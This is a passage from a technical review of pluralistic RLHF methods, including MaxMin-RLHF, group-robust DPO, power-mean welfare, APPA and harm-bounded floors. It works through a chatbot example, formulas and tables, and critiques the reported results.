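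| Minority's share | Reviews, MaxMin | Reviews, shared layer | Maths, MaxMin | Maths, shared layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.590 | 0.687 | 0.239 | 0.310 |
| 5% | 0.628 | 0.690 | 0.137 | 0.288 |
| 10% | 0.647 | 0.706 | 0.194 | 0.293 |
| 15% | – | – | 0.317 | 0.277 |
| 20% | 0.673 | 0.725 | 0.296 | 0.270 |

The shared layer helps most when the minority is small. In the mathematics test, MaxMin-RLHF did better than the shared-layer method once the minority reached 15%, perhaps because the group then had enough data of its own and sharing only diluted its preferences. Both methods did much worse than a maximin policy trained on the true formulas, which scored 0.808 on the reviews.

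Identifying the worst-off group also takes data. Mukherjee and colleagues prove how many comparisons are enough to do this. The number grows with the inverse fourth power of a measure of how clearly the group stands out, so halving that measure multiplies the number by 16.

### Minimising the worst group's loss

*Group Robust Preference Optimization in Reward-free RLHF* (Ramesh, Hu and colleagues, 2024) applies the same idea without reward models. It starts from Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), whose loss is high when the policy does not favour the answers people chose. The method minimises the loss of whichever group has the highest loss.

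The method gives each group a weight and adjusts the weights during training. In simplified form, each update multiplies a group's weight by e^(step size × loss) and then rescales all the weights to add up to 1. Suppose the step size is 0.5 and two groups start with equal weights and losses of 0.4 and 0.9. After one update, the weights are 0.44 and 0.56. If the losses stayed the same for ten updates, the second group's weight would be 0.92. The policy learns more from groups with larger weights, which should reduce their losses. The researchers prove that the method approaches the best possible worst-group loss under conditions that hold when training changes only the model's last layer.

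Group Robust Preference Optimization shares the initials GRPO with Group Relative Policy Optimization, an unrelated and much better-known algorithm in which the "group" is a set of answers. Ali and colleagues tested the better-known algorithm, and Mukherjee and colleagues also mean that one when they mention GRPO as a way to train their policies.

Unlike MaxMin-RLHF, Ramesh and colleagues' method puts the group's name in the prompt, so the policy can answer each group differently. In the chatbot example, it could give A to the majority and B to the minority. They prove that, for a given reward function, the best policy for the worst-off group is then the same as the best policy under the ordinary objective, because a perfectly flexible model can give every group what it wants. The method is still useful because real models have limited capacity and data, and learn some groups' preferences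 less well than others'.

The first test of the robust method used 300 artificial comparisons from two groups. When the groups differed only in size, giving the smaller group's comparisons more weight worked almost as well as the robust method. When the groups were equally large but one was harder to learn, weighting by size could not help, and the robust method reduced the worst group's loss. In some variants of the test, however, one version of the robust method overfitted and led to worse actions than ordinary training.

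The second test used the two-billion-parameter Gemma model and real survey answers from Nigeria, Egypt, India, China and Japan, with 309 to 712 questions per country. Robust training gave lower loss and higher accuracy for the worst-served country, and more even losses across countries. The two countries that gained weight during training appear to be Egypt and Japan. Both had more data than India or China, so giving more weight to countries with less data would have missed them. But the researchers treated each country's most popular answer as its preference and a random alternative as the rejected answer, so the model learned nothing about minority views within a country.

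Ramesh and colleagues report no significant advantage when groups have similar amounts of data and are equally difficult to learn.

### Can groups' rewards be compared?

MaxMin-RLHF identifies the worst-off group by comparing the outputs of separately trained reward models, but ordinary reward fitting does not put those outputs on a common scale. Chakraborty and colleagues do not describe a step that does. As the first section showed, adding a constant to one group's utilities can change the maximin choice without changing any comparison people make.

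The units are also uncertain, because the gap between two fitted rewards reflects only how consistently people choose the better response. One group might choose more consistently than another because its members care more, but also because they read more carefully or have more similar tastes. In *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment*, Brodkey, Tamez and Roth (2026) deal with this by assuming that everyone's utilities lie between 0 and 1, and that the same difference in utility leads to the same choice probabilities for everyone.

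A developer could instead compare each group's result with what that group could have had. This changes the decision in the chatbot example:

| What the rule compares | A | B | C | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest utility | 0.10 | **0.60** | 0.45 | B |
| Lowest share of a group's best possible utility | 0.17 | 0.60 | **0.75** | C |
| Largest shortfall from a group's best possible utility | 0.50 | 0.40 | **0.15** | C |
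| Lowest utility after rescaling each group from 0 to 1 | 0 | 0 | **0.63** | C |

Doubling a group's utilities changes its shortfall but not its share, and adding a constant to them changes its share but not its shortfall. Rescaling each group's utilities so that its worst response scores 0 and its best scores 1 removes both problems, but discards real differences in how much is at stake. In the college admissions example, rescaling makes the higher-income students' loss of 0.05 count as much as the lower-income students' gain of 1.0. Each answer is then worth 1 to one group and 0 to the other, so the maximin rule can't choose between them.

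An average of utilities also needs common units, so abandoning maximin would not avoid the whole problem. Absolute judgements, such as whether an answer is acceptable, give a better basis for comparing groups than preferences between two answers. Groups may still differ, though, in how readily they call something acceptable. Ramesh and colleagues' method compares prediction losses, which have a common unit. But a prediction loss measures how well a model has learned a group's choices, and people can be badly off even if a model predicts their choices perfectly.

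The objection is therefore serious for MaxMin-RLHF as published. A developer has to choose and defend a scale for comparing groups before they can meaningfully say which group is worst off.

### One group deciding for everyone

In the chatbot example, the minority is worse off than the majority unless the chatbot always gives B. So the algorithm would use the minority's reward at every step, and the majority's reward model would have no effect.

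A group with low utility for every option can make the maximin rule do more harm. Suppose a third group, 1% of the population, has utilities of 0.05 for A, 0.04 for B and 0.03 for C. This group is the worst off whatever the chatbot does, so the maximin rule now chooses A. Compared with B, this raises the third group's utility by 0.01 but lowers the original minority's from 0.6 to 0.1. Comparing shortfalls would select C instead, because the third group's shortfall is never more than 0.02 and so wouldn't determine the choice.

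Noise causes a similar problem for Group Robust Preference Optimization. A perfect model has an average loss of 0.69 on a group that splits 50 to 50 on every pair, but 0.33 on a group that splits 90 to 10. The noisier group therefore keeps gaining weight after the model has learned all it can about that group. Subtracting each group's lowest achievable loss would solve this, but would require estimating that loss.

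Limiting the number of clusters gives some protection against tiny or erratic groups. With only two clusters, the algorithm would assign the third group to one of the others, but it would do the same to a small group with a legitimate complaint. The weighting that Oh and colleagues use for countries has a similar drawback, because it reduces the influence of both annotators' errors and strong but sincere disagreement.

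The maximin rule also treats unreasonable demands the same as reasonable ones. In the Tulu2-7B tests, people who wanted unfriendly answers had the same claim to protection as everyone else. Before training, a developer has to decide which groups get a reward model, and that decision may matter more than the algorithm.

### What the majority gives up

If a population of 100 moves from C to B, the majority loses 20 in total (0.25 each) and the minority gains 3 (0.15 each). If the minority were a single person, the other 99 would lose 24.75 in total so that this person could gain 0.15.

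Someone who accepts the egalitarian principle could reply that the majority is still no worse off than the minority. The method also averages each group's reward over many prompts, so it could give A or C on this prompt if the minority does well on others. But the majority still loses out if the minority does badly on most prompts and gains little from being helped.

Maximin can also pass up improvements that hurt nobody. Suppose a fourth response were worth 0.9 to the majority and 0.6 to the minority. It would be better than B for the majority and no worse for the minority, but maximin would rank the two equally because the lowest utility is 0.6 for both. Breaking ties by average utility fixes this.

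In experiments so far, MaxMin-RLHF has harmed the majority little. In the Tulu2-7B tests, the first group in each pair did slightly better with MaxMin-RLHF than with the ten-to-one single reward. But those groups often agreed about which answers were good, so the tests provide little evidence about sharper conflicts. Ramesh and colleagues acknowledge that focusing on the worst group may be too conservative and reduce average performance, and offer a setting that mixes the worst-group loss with the average loss.

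Training on the lowest group reward doesn't always produce the best result, even for the worst-off group. *A Systematic Evaluation of Preference Aggregation in Federated RLHF for Pluralistic Alignment* (2025) compared ways to combine rewards from separate groups. In one test, using the minimum made the groups' results almost equal, with a fairness index of about 0.99, but the worst-served group scored about 0.28. A rule called Alpha gave the worst-served group a score of 0.31, with a slightly lower fairness index of 0.97.

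### Evidence from real people

Tests of MaxMin-RLHF with human annotators are hard to find. Chakraborty and colleagues simulated people's preferences with classifiers and GPT-4, and Mukherjee and colleagues simulated them with formulas. Real annotators are less consistent than a model following a one-sentence instruction, and they rarely fall into two clear groups, so it would probably be harder to cluster them and to identify the worst-off group.

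Studies with human data have mostly tested rules other than MaxMin. *Democratic Preference Alignment via Sortition-Weighted RLHF* (2026) uses real raters from the multinational PRISM dataset but weights them by sortition, which means choosing a representative panel by lot. This corrects for who happened to take part, but a small minority still gets only a small share of the influence.

Brodkey and colleagues looked at the worst-served group, using people's ratings of four coffees. They simulated one comparison per person from the ratings and trained a policy on the comparisons. For each group, they divided the average utility of the best single choice or lottery by the utility the policy delivered, so a ratio of 1 means the group did as well as it could have with one policy for all its members. The worst group's ratio averaged 1.08, compared with 1.28 for a method that ignored groups. Their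 policy could recommend different coffees to different groups, whereas MaxMin-RLHF would have had to serve everyone the same one.

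## Settings between the average and the worst-off group

The maximin rule can make the majority much worse off for a small gain to the minority, while maximizing the average can neglect a minority almost completely. Developers can also choose a rule in between from the *power-mean* family, which ranges from the average to maximin. A single exponent sets how much extra weight the worse-off get.

### One exponent

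Zhong, Gao and colleagues (2024), in *Provable Pluralistic Alignment*, use this family to compare ways of training one policy for several groups. If group *g* has utility *u_g* and weight η_*g*, and the weights add up to 1, the power mean with exponent *p* is

(Σ η_*g* × *u_g*^*p*)^(1/*p*)

An exponent of 1 gives the average. As *p* approaches 0, the formula approaches the product of the utilities, each raised to the power of its group's weight, which is a weighted form of Nash welfare. As *p* falls towards minus infinity, it approaches the lowest utility. Exponents above 1 would favour unequal outcomes, so the family stops at 1. With population weights of 0.8 and 0.2, the chatbot example gives:

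| Exponent | A | B | C | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (average) | **0.820** | 0.600 | 0.770 | A |
| 0.5 | 0.745 | 0.600 | **0.760** | C |
| 0 (product) | 0.631 | 0.600 | **0.748** | C |
| −1 | 0.357 | 0.600 | **0.722** | C |
| −5 | 0.138 | 0.600 | **0.602** | C |
| −6 | 0.131 | **0.600** | 0.580 | B |
| −∞ (minimum) | 0.100 | **0.600** | 0.450 | B |

The choice changes from A to C at an exponent of about 0.59, and from C to B at about −5.1.

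The result depends on the weights as much as on the exponent, except at the minimum itself, where group size has no effect. If the two groups counted equally, C would win even at an exponent of 1, and B would overtake it at about −0.6. If the minority were 1% of the population, A would win under the product, and B would not win until the exponent fell to about −16.

The effect of an exponent also depends on where the developer sets the zero point for utility. Adding 1 to everyone's utility for every response doesn't change how anyone compares the responses, but at an exponent of 0, A now scores 1.77 and C scores 1.76, so the choice switches from C to A. The larger the constant, the more any given exponent behaves like the average. Zhong and colleagues add a constant to their rewards because the formula only works with positive numbers, and they acknowledge that a different constant can change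 which policy is best.

### Groups that share only their scores

*Federated learning* trains a model on data that stays with its owners. In a federated version of RLHF, a central server sends the policy's answers to each group, which scores them privately and returns only the scores. The server then combines the scores into one reward. A team at the University of California, Irvine, compared ways to do this in two studies.

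The first, *A Systematic Evaluation of Preference Aggregation in Federated RLHF for Pluralistic Alignment*, appeared in December 2025. It used Google's two-billion-parameter Gemma and 2,554 multiple-choice questions from the Pew Research Center's surveys of international opinion, and treated each country as a group. In one task, the model estimated what share of people would choose each option, and in the other it ranked the options by popularity. The model had to give the same answer for every country.

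Each country scored the model's answer by comparing it with a prediction from PluralLLM, a small model that estimates a group's opinions from a few examples. The server combined the scores by taking their minimum, average or maximum, or by using an adaptive rule. All the results therefore measure agreement with PluralLLM's predictions, which may differ from what people in those countries answered.

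The adaptive rule builds on an earlier formula called *alpha aggregation*:

(1/α) × log(average over groups of e^(α × score))

Alpha aggregation equals the average at α = 0 and approaches the minimum as α falls towards minus infinity. Hahami and colleagues use the same formula for pessimistic rewards, with possible scores in place of groups and −1/β in place of α. So α is not a power-mean exponent. Changing the unit of measurement can change which option ranks highest under alpha aggregation, but adding a constant to every score cannot. The reverse is true of the power mean.

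The Irvine team replaced the single α with a separate weight for each group, which changes during training. Srewa, Zhao and Elmalaki (2026), in *APPA*, their follow-up from April 2026, give the full procedure:

1. Keep a running record *h_g* of how well the policy has served each group. After each round, the new record is 0.8 times the old one plus 0.2 times the group's latest average score.
2. Give each group a weight α_*g* proportional to e^((1 − *h_g*)/*T*), with *T* = 0.1, and scale the weights to add up to 1.
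3. For each question, use log(average over groups of e^(α_*g* × score_*g*)) as the reward.
4. If the groups' scores are already nearly equal, use their plain average instead.

Suppose two groups have records of 0.8 and 0.6. Their weights are proportional to e² and e⁴, which gives 0.12 and 0.88. If their records differed by 0.02 instead, the second group's weight would be only 1.2 times the first's.

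All the α_*g* are positive, although a positive α favours the best-served group in the original formula. The rule still helps groups that are behind because it gives them larger weights. When there are many groups and no single weight dominates, the formula is close to an ordinary weighted average divided by the number of groups. APPA therefore resembles Group Robust Preference Optimization, which also raises a group's weight when the policy serves it badly.

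In the chatbot example, APPA's formula ranks B above C when the minority's record trails the majority's by more than about 0.05. When the gap is smaller, it ranks C above B, as does the plain average of the two groups. Without a KL penalty, training would move back and forth between the two responses and settle on giving B most of the time.

### When training on the minimum fails the worst-off group

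In the previous section's test, the worst-served group scored about 0.28 under the minimum and 0.31 under the adaptive rule. The test trained the model to rank options using Kendall's tau, which measures how similar two rankings are, but the scores measure how often the ranking was exactly right. A policy can improve on the first measure without improving on the second, so this result alone doesn't show that the minimum is a poor rule.

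The worst-served country's scores on a third measure, based on the Borda count, show no clear winner among the four rules:

| Score used in training | Minimum | Average | Maximum | Adaptive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kendall's tau | 0.41 | 0.40 | **0.44** | 0.42 |
| Borda score | 0.44 | **0.47** | 0.45 | 0.45 |
| Exact match | 0.41 | **0.44** | **0.44** | 0.42 |

The maximum rewards the policy for pleasing whichever country is already happiest, yet it never did worse here than the minimum. The countries probably agree enough that pleasing one also helps the others, and the researchers suggest that the survey may be relatively easy to align across groups. They also conclude that the adaptive rule protects the worst-served group best. But the 0.61 they give in the text as its worst-group score under Borda training is the average over all countries in their results table, where the worst-group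 score is 0.45.

There is also a structural reason why training on the minimum can fail. Both studies combine the scores separately for each question, but judge the result by each group's average over all questions. Suppose the policy answers two questions for two groups:

| | First group | Second group |
|---|---|---|
| Question 1, bold answer | 1.0 | 0.3 |
| Question 1, cautious answer | 0.4 | 0.4 |
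| Question 2, bold answer | 0.3 | 1.0 |
| Question 2, cautious answer | 0.4 | 0.4 |

Taking the minimum for each question favours the cautious answers, because their lowest reward is 0.4 and that of the bold answers is 0.3. Both groups then average 0.4, whereas the bold answers would give both an average of 0.65. Siddique, Li and colleagues (2026) similarly argue in *Inference-Time Policy Alignment for Fair Reinforcement Learning* that, for agents that act over many steps, a fairness rule should apply to what each party receives in total, not to each step. MaxMin-RLHF avoids the problem by averaging each group's reward before finding the lowest. APPA partly avoids it because its weights depend on a record that covers many questions.

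### What APPA achieved

Srewa and colleagues tested Gemma, Meta's Llama 3.2 (3 billion parameters) and Alibaba's Qwen3 (0.6 billion parameters). They added OpinionQA, a collection of American survey answers grouped by politics, religion, income and other characteristics. Each table cell gives the average score across groups, then the worst-served group's score. Higher scores are better.

| Test | Minimum | Average | APPA |
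|---|---|---|---|
| Countries, shares, Gemma | 0.834 / 0.808 | 0.839 / 0.812 | **0.861 / 0.843** |
| Countries, shares, Llama | 0.826 / 0.801 | 0.826 / 0.802 | **0.848 / 0.834** |
| Countries, ranking, Gemma | 0.475 / 0.420 | 0.469 / 0.359 | **0.511 / 0.461** |
| Countries, ranking, Llama | 0.451 / 0.431 | 0.526 / 0.417 | **0.536 / 0.487** |
| US groups, shares, Gemma | 0.858 / 0.828 | 0.860 / 0.823 | **0.872 / 0.842** |
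| US groups, shares, Llama | 0.856 / 0.811 | 0.859 / 0.824 | **0.872 / 0.841** |
| US groups, ranking, Gemma | 0.500 / 0.312 | **0.518** / 0.309 | 0.503 / **0.315** |
| US groups, ranking, Llama | 0.434 / **0.294** | 0.475 / 0.270 | **0.499** / 0.285 |

APPA usually has the best score for the worst-served group, but the minimum did better on the American ranking task with both Llama and Qwen (0.237 to 0.230 with Qwen). On the American shares task with Qwen, the minimum had a higher average than APPA, 0.823 to 0.780.

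The paper's headline result is that APPA improved the worst-served group's score by up to 28% over plain averaging. This figure comes from Gemma's ranking of the countries' answers, where APPA scored 0.461 and averaging scored 0.359. But the original model had scored 0.434, and supervised fine-tuning on each question's most popular answer lowered this to 0.329 before reinforcement learning began. Averaging recovered less than a third of the loss, and APPA finished slightly above the original score.

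APPA's average scores are harder to explain, because it beat plain averaging on the average itself in at least ten of the twelve combinations of model, survey and task. If training works well, a policy trained to maximise the average should score highest on it, so some of the averaging runs must have trained poorly. With Qwen, averaging lowered the average score for the countries' shares from 0.730 before reinforcement learning to 0.726. APPA may produce a reward that is easier to learn from. That would be useful, but these results would then be little evidence of how much average performance a developer must give up for fairness.

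The *fairness index* in both studies also needs careful interpretation because it is highest when all groups score the same. An answer that scores 0.1 for every group would get a perfect 1.

### How much data each rule needs

Zhong and colleagues prove the same error bound for the average, the product and the minimum, so their guarantee for the minimum, which depends on the worst-off group, does not require much more data than their guarantee for the average. They assume that every comparison carries its group's label and that the groups' reward functions are built from a few shared components, like the low-rank reward models described earlier.

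Their method first fits all the groups' rewards together. It then works out which other reward functions would also be plausible given the data, and chooses the policy whose welfare is highest under the least favourable of them. The shortfall from the best possible welfare is at most a constant times

*C* × √[(*r*² + *d* *r*² log *d* / *M* + log(*M*/δ)) / *n*]

Here *n* is the number of comparisons per group, *M* the number of groups, *d* the number of features describing a response and *r* the number of shared components. δ is the chance that the guarantee fails, and *C* grows when the data contain little information about the kind of responses the best policy would give. Quadrupling the comparisons per group halves the bound. Adding groups also lowers it, because each group adds information about the shared components. With 1,000 features and three components, going from 10 groups to 100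 cuts the bound to about a third if *C* stays the same.

So the choice of welfare function can be mainly moral, since no rule has to be rejected in advance for needing too much data. But the bound is only an upper limit, and the real errors may differ between rules. *C* depends on the best policy, which changes with the rule, and on whichever group the data cover worst. If groups supply different amounts of data, *n* is the smallest group's number, so a small minority still determines the guarantee. The result doesn't contradict Mukherjee and colleagues' finding that identifying the worst-off group can take a great deal of data, because mistaking one group for another does little harm when the two are almost equally badly off.

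The theory also assumes that the groups are known in advance, that they count equally and that people report their preferences honestly. Zhong and colleagues tested their method on a small simulated problem with 24 groups, where it came closer to the best Nash welfare than either pooling the comparisons or fitting each group separately.

### Turning a curved target into straight ones

Nonlinear rules are also harder to train on. If a developer has trained one policy for each reward, a known formula combines these policies into the best policy for any weighted average of the rewards, without more training. The formula doesn't work for other exponents, so each new exponent would normally require training again. *Projection Optimization* (Xiong and Singh, 2025) presents a way to avoid this retraining.

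The method starts with a target set of all reward combinations whose power mean is at least some number *c*. It finds the point in the set closest to the policy's current rewards, and the direction to that point gives a weight for each reward. It then finds the policy that maximizes the weighted average, mixes it with the earlier policies and repeats.

With the minimum as the chatbot's rule and *c* = 0.6, the method starts from equal weights. The best response is C, which gives the majority 0.85 and the minority 0.45. The majority is already above 0.6, so the nearest point in the target is (0.85, 0.6). All the weight therefore goes to the minority, and the next policy is B. An even mixture of C and B gives 0.725 and 0.525, so the weight stays on the minority and the method adds B again. After ten rounds, the chatbot uses C a tenth of the time, and the minority gets 0.585. With more rounds,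 the mixture approaches B, the maximin choice.

The developer has to choose *c* as well as the exponent. With *c* = 0.5, the method would stop at the even mixture of C and B, since both groups are already above 0.5. A lottery with two-thirds C and one-third B would raise the majority to 0.77 and still leave the minority with 0.5.

Xiong and Singh tested the method on the seven-billion-parameter Llama 2, with harmlessness, helpfulness and humour as the rewards. With an exponent of 0.5 and equal weights on harmlessness and helpfulness, the policy's rewards were 0.015 from the target, compared with 0.078 and 0.103 for two methods that use only weighted averages. Training directly on the nonlinear reward gave a distance of 1.314. That version had to replace negative rewards with zero, because power means require non-negative numbers, and they suspect that this left the policy with little to learn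 from.

The new method had mixed results against MaxMin-RLHF. The lower of its two rewards was better than MaxMin-RLHF's for harmlessness and helpfulness (0.034 versus −0.135) but worse for harmlessness and humour (1.097 versus 1.146). In another test with two groups, the new method beat a variant of MaxMin-RLHF in seven of ten settings. The researchers defined these groups only by different exponents and targets, without using human judgements.

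### Keeping a minority's signal from being swamped

Even with a suitable welfare function, the training algorithm can distort each group's influence. Group Relative Policy Optimization judges an answer by subtracting the average reward of a set of answers and dividing by their standard deviation. Wang, Peters and colleagues (2026), in *Personalized Group Relative Policy Optimization for Heterogenous Preference Alignment*, a paper from Apple, argue that this favours the majority. Their version, P-GRPO, compares each reward with the history of the user's own preference group:

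signal = (reward − group's past average) / group's past standard deviation

Suppose the majority's answers usually score 0.8 and the minority's 0.3, each with a standard deviation of 0.1. An answer that scores 0.4 with a minority user is better than usual for that group. But in a batch with 80% majority users, the average is 0.7 and the standard deviation 0.22, so the answer gets a signal of −1.3 and training discourages it. If the answer is compared with the minority group's past scores instead, the signal is +1.

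In the paper's equations, however, all the answers in a set are for the same user, so the majority's rewards would never enter the minority's average. P-GRPO would then mainly add information about whether the whole set was better or worse than usual for that group.

The researchers tested P-GRPO on predicting which film someone would watch next. They grouped users by their profiles and used the eight-billion-parameter Qwen3:

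| Method | Accuracy | Gap between best- and worst-served groups |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary algorithm | 71.9% | 12.5 points |
| Separate averages for each group within a batch | 73.7% | 11.2 points |
| Variational preference learning | 75.3% | 23.2 points |
| P-GRPO | 75.7% | 11.3 points |

P-GRPO improved accuracy by 3.8 points but narrowed the gap by only 1.2 points. Elsewhere, in what appears to be the same comparison, the paper reports 65.8% for P-GRPO and 63.8% for the ordinary algorithm, a difference of 2 points. The gain disappeared when the researchers assigned users to groups at random, so the method depends on meaningful groups.

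P-GRPO puts groups' rewards on a similar scale, but it gives no extra weight to badly off groups, and a larger group still supplies more of the training signal. If the chatbot had to give everyone the same response, P-GRPO would favour A at the start of training. It can serve a minority well because the policy receives information about the user and can adapt its response.

### Who picks the exponent?

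In all this work, the researchers choose the setting. Zhong and colleagues leave the choice of welfare function to whoever uses the method. APPA's weights change during training, but researchers still set its *T*, which has much the same effect as an exponent. A *T* near zero puts almost all the weight on the group with the lowest record, and a very large *T* weights every group equally. Srewa and colleagues used 0.1 throughout and left a fuller search to future work.

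Xiong and Singh suggest learning the exponent from people's preferences, though they don't develop a method. A developer could ask people to choose between outcomes for a whole population. If someone knows what each response is worth to each group and thinks the chatbot should give C, their choice implies an exponent between about −5.1 and 0.59. Further questions with different utilities would narrow the range. People would disagree about these choices too, and the developer would have to decide whose answers count.

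The exact exponent often won't matter. Everyone whose exponent lies between −5.1 and 0.59 can agree on C, including people who would disagree in other cases. A developer could therefore train policies at several settings, show what each group gains and loses, and report where the decision changes. Projection optimisation reduces the computation this takes, because it can reuse the same trained policies for every exponent.

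## A guaranteed minimum for every person or group

Power-mean rules give extra weight to badly served groups, but no exponent guarantees a group any particular level of utility. A developer who wants such a guarantee can set a floor on utility for each person or group, then maximise average utility among the policies that meet every floor. Wojtowicz and colleagues call this *harm-bounded alignment*. These floors apply to how well the trained model serves people, unlike Ding and colleagues' minimums, which applied to how accurately the training data represent them.

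### Measuring what a model does for each person

The method describes each response by a list of numbers, its *features*, such as how detailed or how warm it is. A person's utility for a response is a weighted sum of its features, and each person has their own weights. For each question, the model chooses between two responses. A person's *welfare* is the average utility they get from the model's choices minus the average they would get from choosing by coin toss, so negative welfare means a coin toss would serve them better.

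Welfare depends on the model's parameters in a complicated way, because choice probabilities follow the logistic curve. Wojtowicz and colleagues avoid this problem by summarising the whole model in one *impact vector*:

impact = average over questions of (features of first response − features of second) × (probability of choosing the first − ½)

Suppose a chatbot faces two equally common questions. On one, the first response is one unit more detailed and one unit less warm than the second, and the chatbot chooses it 80% of the time, which contributes 0.3 × (1, −1). On the other, the first response is one unit more detailed and one unit warmer, and the chatbot chooses it 90% of the time, which contributes 0.4 × (1, 1). The average of the two contributions is (0.35, 0.05). Someone who weights detail at 2 and warmth at 1 has a welfare of 2 × 0.35 + 1 × 0.05 = 0.75. Someone who weights them at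 −1 and 3 has a welfare of −0.20.

Each person's welfare is therefore a weighted sum of the entries in the impact vector, so it is *linear* in the impact. The achievable impacts form a convex shape with flat sides. A developer can first choose the best point in this shape and then work out which parameters produce it. A real model can only come close to points on the surface, where it would answer some questions with certainty, because its parameters would have to grow without limit to reach them.

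A floor *b* for one person means that their weighted sum must be at least *b*. This removes part of the shape with a straight cut. Finding the highest average welfare in what remains is a linear programme, a type of problem that standard software solves routinely.

### The price of a floor

Wojtowicz and colleagues prove that the best policy under a set of floors also maximises an ordinary weighted average, in which person *n* has the weight

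*w_n* + η_*n*

Here *w_n* is the person's original weight and η_*n* is an extra weight that is never negative. The extra weight can be positive only for people whose floor *binds*, meaning that the policy leaves them exactly at their floor. It equals the amount by which average welfare falls for each unit that the person's floor rises.

The same mathematics applies to lotteries over the chatbot's responses A, B and C. With a floor of 0.4, C was the best single response, but it gives the minority 0.45, slightly more than the floor requires. The chatbot can use the difference to give A one time in seven and C otherwise:

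| | Majority | Minority | Average over people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always C | 0.850 | 0.450 | 0.770 |
| A one time in seven, otherwise C | 0.871 | 0.400 | 0.777 |

The minority's floor binds, so its weight rises from 0.2 to about 0.34 while the majority's stays at 0.8. Raising the floor by 0.01 would lower the average by about 0.0014. The average keeps falling at this rate until the floor reaches 0.45, where the chatbot always gives C. Beyond that, the chatbot has to mix in B, and the same increase in the floor lowers the average about eight times as much. Wojtowicz and colleagues prove that the rate of loss never decreases as a floor gets higher.

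Training still has to include a check on the floor itself, because the extra weight alone doesn't determine the policy. With weights of 0.8 and 0.34, A and C have the same weighted average, so a developer who relied only on these weights could end up with a model that always gives A and leaves the minority with 0.1.

The floor also applies only to the average, so one time in seven the minority still gets the response that is nearly worthless to it. A person's average over all questions could likewise meet the floor while the model serves them badly on every question about one topic, such as religion. Preventing this would require a separate floor for each topic.

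### Four places to set it

Wojtowicz and colleagues suggest four floors. The first requires that nobody be worse off than under a model that chooses at random. The second replaces that model with a *random dictatorship*, which picks a person at random and gives their favourite response. The third lets each person fall below the random model by up to a set fraction of the most they could gain over it. The strictest is the maximin value, the highest floor that everyone can share.

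The table shows each floor for the chatbot example. The random model gives A, B and C equally often, the random dictatorship weights the groups by size, and the permitted loss is half of each group's best possible gain.

| Floor | Policy | Majority | Minority | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | A | 1.00 | 0.10 | 0.82 |
| Random dictatorship | A 71%, C 29% | 0.96 | 0.20 | 0.81 |
| Limited loss | A 50%, C 50% | 0.93 | 0.28 | 0.80 |
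| Random model | A 19%, C 81% | 0.88 | 0.38 | 0.78 |
| Highest shared floor | B | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.60 |

Random dictatorship would give the majority 0.92 and the minority 0.20. The policy under the floor based on it raises the majority to 0.96 and leaves the minority at 0.20, because it can use the compromise C, which random dictatorship never picks because it is nobody's favourite. With the highest shared floor, maximizing the average also chooses between policies that tie under plain maximin training.

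The first three floors also don't require common units across people, because each compares a person's result with something else that the same person could have had. Doubling all of someone's utilities, or adding a constant to them, doesn't change whether a policy meets their floor. Maximin training and fixed floors such as 0.4 lack this property. The developer still needs common units to calculate the average.

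### Floors that conflict

A chatbot can't give both groups 0.7, because the most both can get at once is 0.6. Two floors can conflict even if each is possible on its own. For example, the developer could guarantee the majority 0.9 or the minority 0.4, but any lottery that gives the majority 0.9 leaves the minority with at most 0.33. The developer then has to lower one of the floors, and the mathematics doesn't determine which.

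The "no worse than random" floor can always be met, because the random model meets it, but it can prevent any model from doing better than random for anyone. Suppose three people's weights on detail and warmth are (1, 0), (0, 1) and (−1, −1). These weights add up to zero, so the three people's welfare always does too. If none of them may do worse than random, then none can do better, and the only impact that satisfies all three is zero. The model could then do no better than random for anyone, even if a thousand other people all wanted more detail. The more varied a population is, the more likely it is to contain such a combination. Setting floors for groups, or setting them slightly below zero, reduces the problem.

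### A test on 2,387 annotators

Wojtowicz and colleagues tested guaranteed minimums on the Community Alignment dataset, the five-country collection of preferences from *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*. They used data from the 2,387 annotators who had made at least 20 choices. An existing language model turned each response into numbers, which the researchers reduced to 15 interpretable features. They fitted each annotator's weights to that person's choices, then calculated each rule's effects on the dataset's questions, without training a chatbot.

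Some annotators had negative welfare under the utilitarian rule, under pooled RLHF and under a random dictatorship. With floors, nobody fell below the chosen level. The method guarantees this by construction, so the loss in average welfare is more informative. That loss grew as the floor rose towards zero, and most of it came from a few people whose floors were binding. Removing one of these people from the data moved the policy back towards the utilitarian one, and the rest of the population gained. The pattern was the same when the floors let each person lose up to 5% of their best possible welfare.

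Some of these few people may have unusual needs, and the method may have estimated others' preferences badly. Annotators made 57 comparisons on average, which is not many for estimating 15 weights. The researchers also estimated how much each person's participation affected every other person, once from a random half of everyone's choices and once from the other half. The two sets of estimates had a correlation of only 0.39. A developer who enforced every individual floor could therefore lower average welfare considerably to protect someone from a harm that is only an estimation error.

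Wojtowicz and colleagues describe two related constraints that could limit the loss. A *public spirit* constraint lets a policy harm someone if the gain to society is large enough relative to the harm. In a move from C to A, each member of the minority loses 0.35 and the average rises by 0.05, so the constraint would allow the move only if the minority gave the average gain at least seven times as much weight as its own loss. The other constraint limits how far the policy may lower everyone else's combined welfare to accommodate one person.

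The guarantees also depend on utility being linear in the chosen features. The researchers checked this by adding a squared term for each feature. On Community Alignment, the more flexible model predicted 77.3% of choices, compared with 74.5% for the linear one, although its probabilities were less accurate. If the flexible model were right, a utilitarian policy based on the linear model would lose only 4% of average welfare. But a floor depends on estimates of individual welfare, and the two models' estimates had a correlation of 0.79, so someone could be above their floor under one model and below it under the other.

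The guarantees require fixed features, but ordinary training changes a language model's internal representation of text, so they hold exactly only if training adjusts just a final linear layer. They also assume that the developer knows which questions users will ask. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) adds that preference data do not update as people and their circumstances change. A guaranteed minimum that held when the developer collected the data may fail a year later.

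### Pooled RLHF as a randomly chosen labeller

Wojtowicz and colleagues prove that ordinary RLHF, which trains a model on pooled comparisons, has the same impact vector as a procedure that picks a labeller at random for each question and gives the answer that labeller chooses. Each person's welfare is therefore the same under both.

The proof uses the fact that, when training loss is at its lowest, the model's choices and the labellers' choices favour each feature to the same degree on average. The impact vector consists of these averages, so the model's impact must equal the labellers'. The model can still differ from the labellers on a single question.

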